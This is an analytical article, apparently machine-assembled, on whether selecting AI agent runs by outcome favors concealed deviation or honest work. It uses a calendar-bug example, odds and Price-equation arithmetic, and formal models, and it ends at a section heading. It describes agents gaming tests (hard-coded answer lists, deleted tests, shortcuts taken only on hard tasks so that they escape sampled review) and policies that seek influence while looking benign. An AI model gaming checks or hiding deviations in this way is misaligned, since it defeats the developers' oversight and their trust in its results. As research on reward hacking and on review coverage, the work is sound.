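# Does Filtering AI Agents by Outcome Favor Concealed Deviation or Genuine Task Performance?

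## What an outcome filter sees and the two predictions about it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps on its own. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final result. Agents produce far more runs than anyone can read, so companies and users commonly judge a run by its visible end result, such as whether the tests passed, the booking exists, or the customer left satisfied. An *outcome filter* is a rule that keeps or discards a run based only on that result. Developers then use the kept runs, for instance as training examples for the next model.

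The filter therefore influences what later agents do, and there are two opposing predictions about how. One is that it produces deception, or something that works like deception, because an agent that reaches a good-looking result without doing the task passes as easily as an honest one. The other is that it mostly produces competence, because doing the task is usually the easiest way to look as if one had done it.

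### One bug, four kinds of run

For example, a coding agent might have to fix a small bug in a calendar program, where a function that adds one month to a date returns the wrong day for dates at the end of January. The agent gets the bug report, a copy of the code and five tests, each of which checks one date. It edits the code and submits a patch. The developer keeps the run if all five tests pass and discards it otherwise.

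Two questions sort the possible runs. Did the agent try to do what the developer asked? And does the result look like success?

| Kind of run | What happens in the calendar task | Tests | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful success | The agent finds the error in the month arithmetic and corrects it | Pass | Keeps |
| Faithful failure | The agent rewrites the arithmetic but overlooks leap years | One fails | Discards |
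| Visible deviation | The agent deletes the tests and leaves the function alone; the developer's own copy of the tests still fails | Fail | Discards |
| Concealed deviation | The agent adds a list of the five tested dates with their right answers and leaves the arithmetic broken | Pass | Keeps |

"Concealed" describes the result and doesn't imply that the agent meant to hide anything. Anyone who opened the patch would immediately notice the list of dates. "Success" means only that the patch passes the tests. An honest repair with a bug that the five tests miss is poor work, but it still counts as a faithful success here because the agent did not deviate.

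The filter gives a faithful success and a concealed deviation the same verdict, and the reason is plain from the rule itself. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for coding agents, writes out the standard version. For each task, sample K runs τ₁, …, τ_K, and keep run τ_k exactly when

T(patch(τ_k)) = 1,

where T is the test suite and patch(τ_k) is the code change that the run ends with. Nothing else about the run enters the formula. The corrected arithmetic and the list of five dates both give 1.

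Real agents do write such lists. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming jobs with visible tests, and one agent submitted a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. Most shortcuts are less blatant. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs several, including copying a published fix, altering the expected outputs, and writing code that branches on the names of test files. In one case, from the date library Carbon, an agent fitted part of its logic to the configuration in a visible test. It is hard to say whether that is a deviation or slightly lazy engineering, and many real runs are similarly ambiguous.

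The same problem occurs outside programming, where *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls it *corrupt success*. The paper studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where an agent that skips a required authorization scores the same as one that follows every step. Between 27% and 78% of the successes counted by the benchmark involved some violation, as judged mostly by a language model. This range gives a rough idea of how often a correct end state comes with a violation, but it overstates deviation in the sense used here because it includes agents that misreported a policy or a price, which a faithful agent can do by mistake.

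Which runs a filter keeps also depends on which result it checks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) deals with *false success*, where an agent says it has finished a task but has not. A filter that checks the database drops those runs, while one that relies on the customer's impression may well keep them.

### Variation, a filter and inheritance

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the parents succeed. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, starts from these conditions. For agents, the counterparts are variation between runs, an outcome filter, and a *heritable disposition*, meaning a tendency passed on by the runs that the filter keeps.

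A language model picks its words partly at random, so ten attempts at the calendar bug give ten different transcripts. But a filter can only keep behavior that appears in some run. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without various cheats that the reward would have favored, because those cheats never came up in any run.

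Filtering changes later runs only if they inherit something from the runs that were kept, a condition that is easy to take for granted. Suppose the developer asks for ten attempts, merges a patch that passes, deletes all ten transcripts and starts the same agent afresh the next morning. The filter has changed the calendar program, perhaps for the worse, but it hasn't changed the agent, so the next ten attempts will contain the same mix as the first ten.

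Training data is the best documented route. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to throw out the runs whose patch fails the tests and train on the rest. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an open model attempted each task ten times, which yielded 6,548 passing runs. A single round of training on those runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from about 11% to about 20%. Some of that gain probably came from fewer malformed commands, which had been the model's main problem, but the next model clearly learned something from the kept runs.

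In this kind of training, the student model learns to imitate every step of a kept run. *From Patches to Trajectories* points out that the student therefore inherits the run's flaws along with its result. Something that happened by accident in one run can become regular behavior in the next model. Animals have no close parallel to this, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, lists the inheritance of acquired traits among the ways evolving AI would differ from organisms.

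Another route is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model directly based on its scores. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes agents that revise their own prompts, strategies, memory and even source code based on experience, and each of these can carry a trick from one run to the next. In the simplest route, a user keeps choosing the agent that seemed to work last time.

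Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is true of a conversation that nobody stores or acts on, but not of the training pipelines above, where a run whose broken function passes the tests enters the training data because it passed.

### Concealment by chance and by strategy

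None of this requires an agent that sets out to deceive. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that 7.6% of one teacher model's kept runs and 9.3% of another's used all 100 permitted steps without finishing properly and passed the tests by accident. These figures show that a run can pass without anything like a plan to pass, but they do not measure deviation, because those agents may have been trying honestly throughout.

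Concealed deviation can arise in the same unplanned way. An agent might have a mild tendency to tailor its code to the examples it sees. On some tasks this produces a patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place, and on others it produces an obvious failure. The filter removes the obvious failures and keeps the rest. After a few rounds of training the agent may look cunning, even though it never thought about the filter in any run. Boudry makes the same point about a moth with deceptive wing markings, which has no idea what it is doing, though how far mimicry carries over to AI is a separate question. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a whole population can likewise come to appear aligned with human wishes without any deliberate deception.

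In *strategic concealment*, by contrast, the agent chooses the concealed route because it has a model of the filter. *The Verification Horizon* includes a category for agents that reason about hidden tests or the grading procedure while deciding on a patch. Such reasoning doesn't prove that an agent is hiding something, but an agent would need it to hide something strategically. Whether such an agent wants the reward itself or is scheming for later influence is a separate question about motive.

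The difference matters in practice when the filter changes. If the developer adds a sixth date to the calendar tests, an agent that found the five-date list by luck now fails, and the trick disappears until another arises by chance. But an agent that understands how the developer will judge it reads the sixth test and adds that date to the list.

### The prediction that filtering favors concealment

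The classic statement is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, notes that machine learning searches through a vast number of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence for its own sake. If they understand their situation, they will score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the designers' intended goal is narrow, so the search might find influence-seeking policies more often than the intended kind. Once such policies exist, rewarding systems that "seem nice and straightforward" only makes seeming that way the best strategy for gaining influence.

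Christiano said he was unsure how often this would happen. One reason it might not is that training modifies successful policies gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right behavior while policies are still too bad at seeking influence to score well that way. He worried about later training, when a small step toward seeking influence improves the score as much as a small step toward understanding the goal.

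*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, extends the argument from a single training process to the whole market. AI systems vary, and companies copy and adapt the ones that do well, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks argues that being useful can help a system spread, but so can merely appearing useful. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will tend to outcompete it. On his account, this selfish behavior doesn't require malice, just as a parasite's doesn't.

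Both arguments cover much more than the calendar bug. Producing a list of five dates is not an attempt to gain influence, and a coding agent that did so would still be far from the systems Christiano feared. But in the calendar case, as with those systems, looking good is enough to be kept. *The behavioral selection model* applies the same idea to a coding agent whose reward depends partly on how many tests it passes. If some tests are wrong, an agent that only cares about passing the correct ones earns less reward than it could, so training pushes against the motive the developers wanted.

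### The reply that honest work wins

The optimistic reply can also be made in evolutionary terms. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote in 2015 that a learned system which failed to do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out". Boudry and Friederich, who quote him, compare this selection to the domestication of dogs. Breeders got docile and obedient dogs by controlling which ones reproduced, and people likewise select among AI systems and can weed out deceit when they find it. Boudry and Friederich argue that deception could evolve in a properly Darwinian way only if it built up over many generations without an effective response from the designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

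They add that the story of the scheming AI is close to circular, since a system that hides its selfishness from the breeder must already be selfish. This is a fair objection to strategic concealment as an explanation of where bad motives come from. It doesn't apply to concealment by chance, because there the filter sorts the agents and the agent needs no prior motive.

A passage from Darwin quoted in the same paper points to a weakness in their analogy: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, which limits the chance of finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. That is true, but a breeder lives with the dog and sees how it behaves over time, while an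 outcome filter checks only one result.

The stronger support for the reply is that, for a bug within an agent's ability, an honest repair is often easier than a shortcut. Developers train agents to do tasks, so the honest repair is often the obvious thing to write, while a shortcut has to be found and may not work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that coding models working on difficult repository tasks typically begin with an honest attempt and search for a leaked answer when that attempt stalls. Such searches are rare on easy problems.

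That finding also shows where the reply is weakest. Suppose that on easy bugs honest attempts pass nine times in ten, while attempted shortcuts pass five times in ten because half of them visibly break. The filter then favors honesty. On hard bugs, honest attempts might pass only once in ten while shortcuts still pass five times, so the same filter favors shortcuts by five to one. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement depends on pass rates like these and on how often somebody looks beyond the outcome. At some level of checking, the *break-even coverage*, concealed deviations and faithful runs survive equally often.

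### Evidence that would tell them apart

Both sides expect some concealed deviation, so finding a case does little to show which is right. Both also predict a rising pass rate, so observing one can't distinguish between them. Selection can also increase real capability and deception together, as it does in one model from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026).

If filtering favors concealment, then after several rounds of filtering and training, agents should produce a larger share of concealed deviations on new tasks than they did at the start. The share should also be larger than for agents trained on runs chosen at random or after careful reading. Without this comparison, an increase might come from harder tasks or from the training itself. If the reply is right, the share should stay flat or fall, and performance on checks the filter never used should rise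 with the pass rate.

Zhao and colleagues built a check of this sort. Their visible tests try each feature of a program separately, and their hidden tests combine the same features. They use the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Every model they tried passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, which fits the prediction that filtering favors genuine task performance. But the upper end of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, which fits the prediction that filtering favors concealed deviation. The measure can overcount reward hacking, because an honest programmer who builds each part correctly but fails to make the parts work together produces the same gap as one who cheats.

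They also compared three ways of searching for a solution. One always keeps the version with the best visible score so far, so it acts as a small outcome filter that passes on the retained code. With OpenAI's Codex agent, this method produced the largest gap of the three. With another agent, OpenCode, a different method produced the largest gap, and keeping the best scorer did better on the hidden tests.

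## The arithmetic of selection by outcome

How quickly an outcome filter changes the mix of runs depends mainly on two pass rates and the amount of checking. Let h be the pass rate of faithful runs and d the pass rate of concealed deviations. Let c be the coverage, the probability that someone examines a deviation beyond its outcome and recognizes it. In the calendar task, h is the share of honest repairs that pass all five tests, and d is the share of date lists that pass them. An agent sometimes mistypes a date, so d can be below 100%. "Concealed" therefore describes an approach whose result usually looks like success.

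### The odds formula

Suppose a batch contains F faithful runs and D concealed deviations. The filter keeps hF of the faithful runs. Of the concealed ones, dD pass the tests, and a reader catches and discards a fraction c of those, which leaves d(1 − c)D. If the next batch has the same mix as the kept runs, then

odds next round = odds now × d(1 − c) / h,

where the odds are the number of concealed deviations per faithful run. Visible deviations don't enter the formula, because none of them pass.

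Concealed deviations gain on faithful runs when d(1 − c) is larger than h, and lose ground when it is smaller. Setting the two equal gives the break-even coverage:

c* = 1 − h/d.

When h is at least d, the break-even coverage is zero, since honest work then holds its own without any checking.

This result does not depend on the habit's starting share. A habit that appears in one run in a million grows by the same factor per round as one that appears in one run in ten, and only needs more rounds to become common. In a small batch, though, a rare habit can disappear by chance.

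*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dividing line for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The paper models a checker that sometimes accepts bad answers and rejects good ones. If the checker accepts good answers at a higher rate than bad ones, the bad ones die out, and its errors only slow this down. If it accepts bad answers at a higher rate, they take over. The paper compares this process to natural selection, because each type of answer becomes more or less common depending on how its score compares with the average.

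### A thousand runs

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 runs and nobody looks beyond the tests.

| Kind of run | Runs | Pass rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Visible deviation | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| Concealed deviation | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 558 |

The filter reduced the share of all deviations from 10% of runs (100 of 1,000) to 3.2% (18 of 558), which is much of what the optimists expect. But the share of concealed deviations rose from 2% to 3.2%, as the pessimists expect.

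The filter removes all the visible deviations in the first round. Concealed deviations gain in every round, because each round multiplies their odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

| | Concealed share of runs | Pass rate | Honest successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| After 1 round | 3.2% | 61.0% | 58.1% |
| After 5 rounds | 14.4% | 64.3% | 51.3% |
| After 10 rounds | 56.2% | 76.9% | 26.3% |

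By the tenth round, concealed deviations outnumber faithful runs. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress, even though honest successes rise briefly and then fall by more than half.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this can happen in reinforcement learning too. It tracks the log-odds of "hacks" (wrong responses that the checker accepts) to correct responses, and shows that the acceptance rate and the hacked share can rise together. In the simplest simulations, the outcome depended on the proportion of accepted responses that were hacks when training began. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

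In the example, a coverage of one third keeps the concealed share at about 2.2%, since 1 − 0.6/0.9 = 1/3. With a coverage of one half, the odds shrink by a quarter each round.

### When the agent improves as well

The table keeps h at 60% for ten rounds, but developers filter runs to get better agents, so honest attempts should pass more often as training goes on. If h rises by five percentage points per round until it reaches 90%, while d stays constant, the concealed share peaks at just under 8%. It falls if h rises above 90%. Honest work can therefore gain share in the long run even if it loses share in the first few rounds.

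*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, gives another reason to expect such improvement. In the model, an agent gets better at an approach in proportion to how often it uses it, so approaches that are common at the start have an advantage. The essay is about *reward-seeking*, where an agent bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking can still overtake ordinary skill in the model, for instance if the agent learns it much faster.

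Reinforcement learning also departs from the odds formula in the early rounds. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, faithful work succeeds 80% of the time and hacking always succeeds. Under the odds formula, the odds of hacking relative to faithful work would grow by a quarter each round from the start. But in the training Geodesic models, the push toward a behavior depends both on how much better than average it scores and on how often the agent already does it. If an agent works faithfully in 20% of runs, hacks in 1% and otherwise fails, the push toward faithful work is about 15 times as strong as the push toward hacking. The agent therefore learns faithful work first, then switches to the hack if training continues long enough.

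*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an idealized version of this training, the behavior with the highest expected reward always becomes dominant eventually. If two behaviors tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start pulls further ahead of the other. An honest starting point therefore decides the outcome only in a tie. Otherwise, it can only delay the rise of a behavior that earns more reward. The length of that delay is hard to estimate from these models, and ten rounds of filtering don't correspond to ten steps of reinforcement learning.

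Growth is not inevitable, either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Over 400 training steps, the share of these wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it fell. The odds formula suggests this is because the tests accept both correct programs and these wrong ones, so neither has much of an advantage. The wrong programs also read like honest attempts, so training may have had no separate habit to strengthen.

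### False alarms and running cost

A reader who looks for deviations will also reject some faithful runs. Let a be the probability that this happens to a given faithful run that passed the tests. The odds then change by a factor of

d(1 − c) / [h(1 − a)],

and the break-even coverage becomes 1 − h(1 − a)/d. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises it from 33% to 40%. If the reader rejects faithful runs as often as deviations, c equals a and the checking achieves nothing. A review of unreliable checkers, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), gives the corresponding rule for reinforcement learning, where the strength of the learning signal is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

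False alarms do less damage when they follow a pattern that honest runs can avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. One of their models learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at the task.

The formula leaves out how much effort a run takes because a plain outcome filter ignores it. An honest repair that takes an hour and a list of dates that takes a minute count the same if both pass. This weakens the argument that honest work wins because it is the easiest way to look successful. Ease may make honest runs more common before filtering or raise their pass rate, but it gives them no further advantage unless the filter also measures effort.

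Some filters do count it. Suppose a developer gives every agent the same computing budget and keeps whatever passes. An agent whose runs cost half as much can make twice as many attempts, so the factor becomes

d(1 − c)/h × (cost of a faithful run)/(cost of a concealed run).

If the shortcut takes half as much effort as honest work, the factor in the example doubles from 1.5 to 3 and the break-even coverage rises from one third to two thirds. If it takes twice as much, the factor is 0.75 and concealed deviations die out even without checking. Strategic concealment could plausibly take more effort than honest work, since the agent has to work out how the filter operates as well as produce a result. *Physics of RL* sets aside penalties for long reasoning, and a reader of the essay objected that reward-seeking that merely relies on ordinary skill shouldn't be worth the effort it takes. Simple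 tricks probably take less effort than honest work, which favors concealed deviation.

### Hard tasks

Difficulty changes the result more than any other factor so far. In the following figures, d stays at 90% and only the pass rate of honest attempts varies.

| Faithful pass rate h | Change in the odds per round, unchecked | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | × 0.95 | 0% |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 33% |
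| 30% | × 3 | 67% |
| 5% | × 18 | 94% |

Keeping d constant is reasonable for a trick like the date list, because copying five answers is no harder when the function is harder to write. Other shortcuts may become less reliable on difficult tasks, which would lower the break-even coverage. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that hacking increased with difficulty for most of the models and environments it tested, which is consistent with the pattern.

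In the extreme case where no honest attempt passes, the filter can keep only deviations. If those fail too, it keeps nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training run in which every attempt at a very hard task failed and the model learned nothing because there was no success to reinforce.

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and an agent may treat them differently. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with h = 95%, and 10% are hard, with h = 5%. The shortcut passes 90% of the time on both kinds of task.

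- An agent that always works faithfully passes 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of its tasks.
- An agent that always takes the shortcut passes 90%.
- An agent that works faithfully on easy tasks and takes the shortcut on hard ones passes 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 90% = 94.5%.

The selective agent does best, although it is honest on nine tasks out of ten. Anyone who sampled a few of its runs would probably think well of it.

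Average pass rates greatly understate the coverage needed here. A developer who knew only that faithful runs pass 86% of the time and shortcuts 90% would calculate a break-even coverage of about 4%. On the hard tasks, where the selective agent deviates, break-even coverage is 94%. If the developer can tell which tasks are hard, examining 94% of them means reading only 9.4% of all runs. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to read nearly all runs.

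### Examining a run and recognizing a deviation

Coverage is the chance that someone examines a run multiplied by the chance that they recognize the deviation in it. A developer who reads half of all runs and spots two thirds of the deviations in them has a coverage of one third, just enough for the 1,000-run example. A developer who reads every run but spots only a quarter of the deviations has a coverage of one quarter, and more reading will not raise it.

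Examining the test results more closely doesn't help either. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, training leaves an identical record of responses, scores and updates. To tell them apart, the developer needs another source of information about correctness, such as an expert's reading of the code or additional tests.

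Coverage that is sufficient on average can still fail if the reader consistently misses one kind of deviation. Suppose that ten of the 20 concealed deviations in the example list the tested dates, and the reader catches two thirds of these. The other ten make a subtle change that the reader never recognizes. Average coverage is one third, the break-even level, but the number of runs with date lists halves each round while the number with the subtle change grows by half. After one round, three quarters of the surviving concealed deviations use the subtle change, and average coverage has dropped to one sixth even though the reader works as carefully as before. After ten rounds, the subtle change accounts for 39% of all runs.

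The experiments by Egashira and colleagues support this. They trained models on sums with decimal numbers and planted errors in the checker. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the checker consistently rewarded one kind of wrong answer, performance stalled or collapsed. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, while another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models. Arithmetic is very different from the office work agents do, but it let the researchers measure every error, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

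Not every gap caused problems. A pattern that was rare at the start and usually came with wrong answers tended to fade, much as a rare hack can in Geodesic's model. Patterns that the model already produced fairly often were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code followed by an invented result, and its performance fell almost to zero.

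Developers may be able to find some gaps before training starts. Zhang sampled solutions from an untrained model, ran them against a much larger set of tests, and noted the tasks where the original tests had let wrong programs through. These were largely the same tasks on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use this check to decide which tasks to review closely, although it can only find deviations that the larger set of tests exposes.

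### Discarding a run or discarding the agent

So far, a developer who catches a deviation discards only that run. Suppose the selective agent attempts 1,000 tasks and deviates on the 100 hard ones, and the developer has a 5% chance of catching each deviation. On average, the developer removes five deviations, and the rest go into the training data if they pass.

The developer could instead discard the whole agent, along with everything it produced, as soon as one deviation comes to light. The agent then survives only if all 100 deviations escape. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is

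0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This lowers the break-even coverage to about 0.1% per deviation, compared with 94% on the hard tasks when the developer discards single runs. The selective agent would contribute 945 passing runs if it survived, against 860 from the always-faithful agent, so it breaks even with a 91% chance of survival, which is roughly its chance at that coverage.

The calculation assumes that each deviation has an independent chance of being caught, but a trick that the reader cannot recognize will escape every time. An agent that deviates only once, perhaps on a task where much is at stake, still has a 95% chance of escaping. If the reader also wrongly flags one faithful run in a thousand, an honest agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without a false alarm, so the developer would throw out most honest agents unless someone investigated each alarm first. And if the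 agent was expensive to train, the developer has a strong reason to call a deviation an isolated mistake.

Moya and colleagues tested a penalty of intermediate severity. When an audit caught a hack, they reduced the probability that the model would produce it, which also affected similar responses because the same model produces them all. In their test with a small language model, ordinary training led to 99.4% of responses being accepted, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses and applying the penalty raised correctness to 95.2%. But all the hacks in this test copied a misleading hint, so the ones the audits caught closely resembled the ones they missed. Agents with a wide range of tricks would be harder to correct this way.

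### The Price equation

The odds formula is a special case of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change. It applies to any trait that can be measured for each member of a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a run's value for the trait, and z̄ is the average of z over all runs. The relative fitness w is the run's chance of passing the filter divided by the average chance. Δz is the difference between a run's trait and that of the runs descended from it, and E is the average over all runs. The covariance is positive when runs with more of the trait are more likely to pass.

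After filtering, each run counts w times as much as before, and its descendants have the trait value z + Δz, so the new average is E[w(z + Δz)]. Because w averages to 1, subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz). The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to transmission.

Applied to the 1,000 runs, the selection term gives both earlier results. A concealed deviation has a fitness of 0.9/0.558 = 1.61. If z is 1 for a concealed deviation and 0 for any other run, the covariance is 0.02 × 1.61 − 0.02, or +1.2 percentage points. If z is instead 1 for every deviation, visible or concealed, the covariance is 0.02 × 1.61 − 0.10, or −6.8 percentage points.

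The lasting effect of selection depends on inheritance, which the transmission term accounts for. *The Price Equation Program* points out that if descendants copy their parents exactly, Δz is zero and the covariance is the whole change. Transmission cancels the 1.2 points that selection added if the developer never trains on the kept runs, or if it does but 38% of the descendants of concealed deviations go back to honest work. In either case, the concealed share stays level without any checking.

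If the trait is the pass rate itself, the selection term equals the variance in pass rates divided by their mean, so it is never negative. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives this result, a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection, and notes that it guarantees rising fitness only if mutation doesn't interfere. In the example, the selection term accounts for the increase from 55.8% to 61.0% in the first round. The guarantee applies only to passing the filter, so honest successes can still fall, as they later do.

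Using the equation requires first defining the population. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* lists the entity on which selection acts as the first element of Price's covariance. A caught deviation reduces the fitness of a single run to zero if the entities are runs, but that of an agent and all its runs if the entities are agents, which is why the two penalties have such different effects.

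A covariance alone doesn't prove that selection is at work, as Andy Gardner explains in *Price's equation made clear*. Deviations and pass rates might both rise because a developer switched to a new set of tasks, rather than because of the filter. The equation also doesn't predict future changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models and find that it closely tracks measured changes in small ones, but they describe it as a method of accounting. It can divide a change that has already happened into selection and transmission. Forecasting later rounds would also require knowing how h, d and c will change as the agents and their tasks change.

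## Mathematical models and simulations of selection on appearances

The odds formula takes the pass rates and the coverage as given. Several formal models start instead from assumptions about how an agent comes to look good and how much of its work an evaluator can see. Some imply that selection always increases deception, and others that even a very strict filter does no harm. Each model's conclusion depends mostly on one or two of its assumptions.

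### Capability and deception as separate advantages

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London models AI programs that design their own successors. People control only a program's fitness, meaning how much computing power its successors receive.

In this setup, fitness can fall forever, whatever people reward, if every program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris therefore adds a condition called *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further copies. A developer who archives each version of a model and keeps using the archived versions would nearly meet this condition.

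If locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any line of descent can reach. Suppose that value is 2 and η is 10%. The locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation, and all their descendants stay in this group. Outside the group, programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their successors to the group, which leaves them a growth factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The group's share of the population therefore approaches 100%, and the same argument works for 1.99 or any other threshold below 2.

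Harris then splits fitness into two parts,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from genuine capability and f_D from deceiving evaluators. The model assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under these assumptions, selection drives both parts to their maximum.

The proof is geometric, with capability on the horizontal axis and deception on the vertical axis. If capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 2, the possible combinations fill a rectangle. Points with the same total fitness lie on a diagonal line. The highest diagonal that touches the rectangle has a total of 8, and it touches only at the top right corner, where capability and deception are both at their maximum. Average fitness converges to 8, so the population must approach that corner.

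Harris's model adds capability and deception, so deception gives the same advantage at every level of capability. That is a strong assumption for a filter that only passes or fails runs. Suppose an agent can do a share q of its tasks and disguises a share s of its failures. Its pass rate is then q + (1 − q)s. With s at 50%, deception raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% for a mediocre agent, but only from 95% to 97.5% for a very good one. Deception still raises the pass rate whenever q is below 100%, but its advantage shrinks as the agent improves.

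Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the selection for deceiving human judges, but he acknowledges that reward hacking could continue. The five tests in the calendar task, for example, are objective, yet the list of dates still passes them. Objective criteria therefore address mainly the concealed deviations that rely on persuading someone.

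Convergence means only that almost all programs end up near the maximum fitness. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can still be terrible even as the share of such programs approaches zero. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

### When both draw on one budget

An agent with a fixed amount of computing time can't maximize both task performance and concealment, because time spent disguising a failure can't go toward fixing the bug. Which one selection favors then depends on how much each kind of effort improves the agent's chance of passing the filter.

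If returns are constant, selection favors agents that spend all their time on whichever of honest work and deception adds more fitness per hour. For example, if an hour of honest work adds 3 points of fitness and an hour of deception adds 2, the fittest agent does only honest work. Diminishing returns favor a mixture. If the fitness from each activity grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and honest work adds twice as much as deception for the same time, the fittest agent spends 80% of its time on honest work and 20% on deception.

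The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of choice in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure more easily than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI agents. They divide the quality of a piece of work into several aspects, of which the evaluation measures only some. The agent acts as if it gave each aspect the weight

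λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Here w is the aspect's value to the developer, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects, and the work is worth less to the developer than it could be.

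In the calendar task, the two aspects might be right answers on the five tested dates and right answers on all other dates. Suppose each is worth 1 to the developer, the tests reward only the first, also at 1, and quality again grows with the square root of effort. The best split of effort would be equal. At λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the tested dates, and the value of the work falls by about 5% from what an equal split would give. At λ = 0.9, the agent puts 99% into them, and the value is 23% lower than with an equal split.

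This distortion doesn't require skill at deception, so the model applies more widely than Harris's but is less specific. An agent that is careful about the tested dates and careless about the others may still be trying to do the task, so the theorem covers shoddy work as well as deviation.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the developer writes one check per tool. With 10 tools there are at least 14.5 aspects on average, of which the checks cover at most 69%. With 100 tools there are at least 595, of which the checks cover at most 17%. As the number of tools grows, the share covered approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

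The weakest assumption is that each check measures a single aspect. A test that runs a whole program can depend on hundreds of interactions. It doesn't show which of them failed, but it gives the agent some reason to get all of them right. How fast the measured share falls in practice therefore depends on what kind of checks developers write.

### A test signal that differs from the true value

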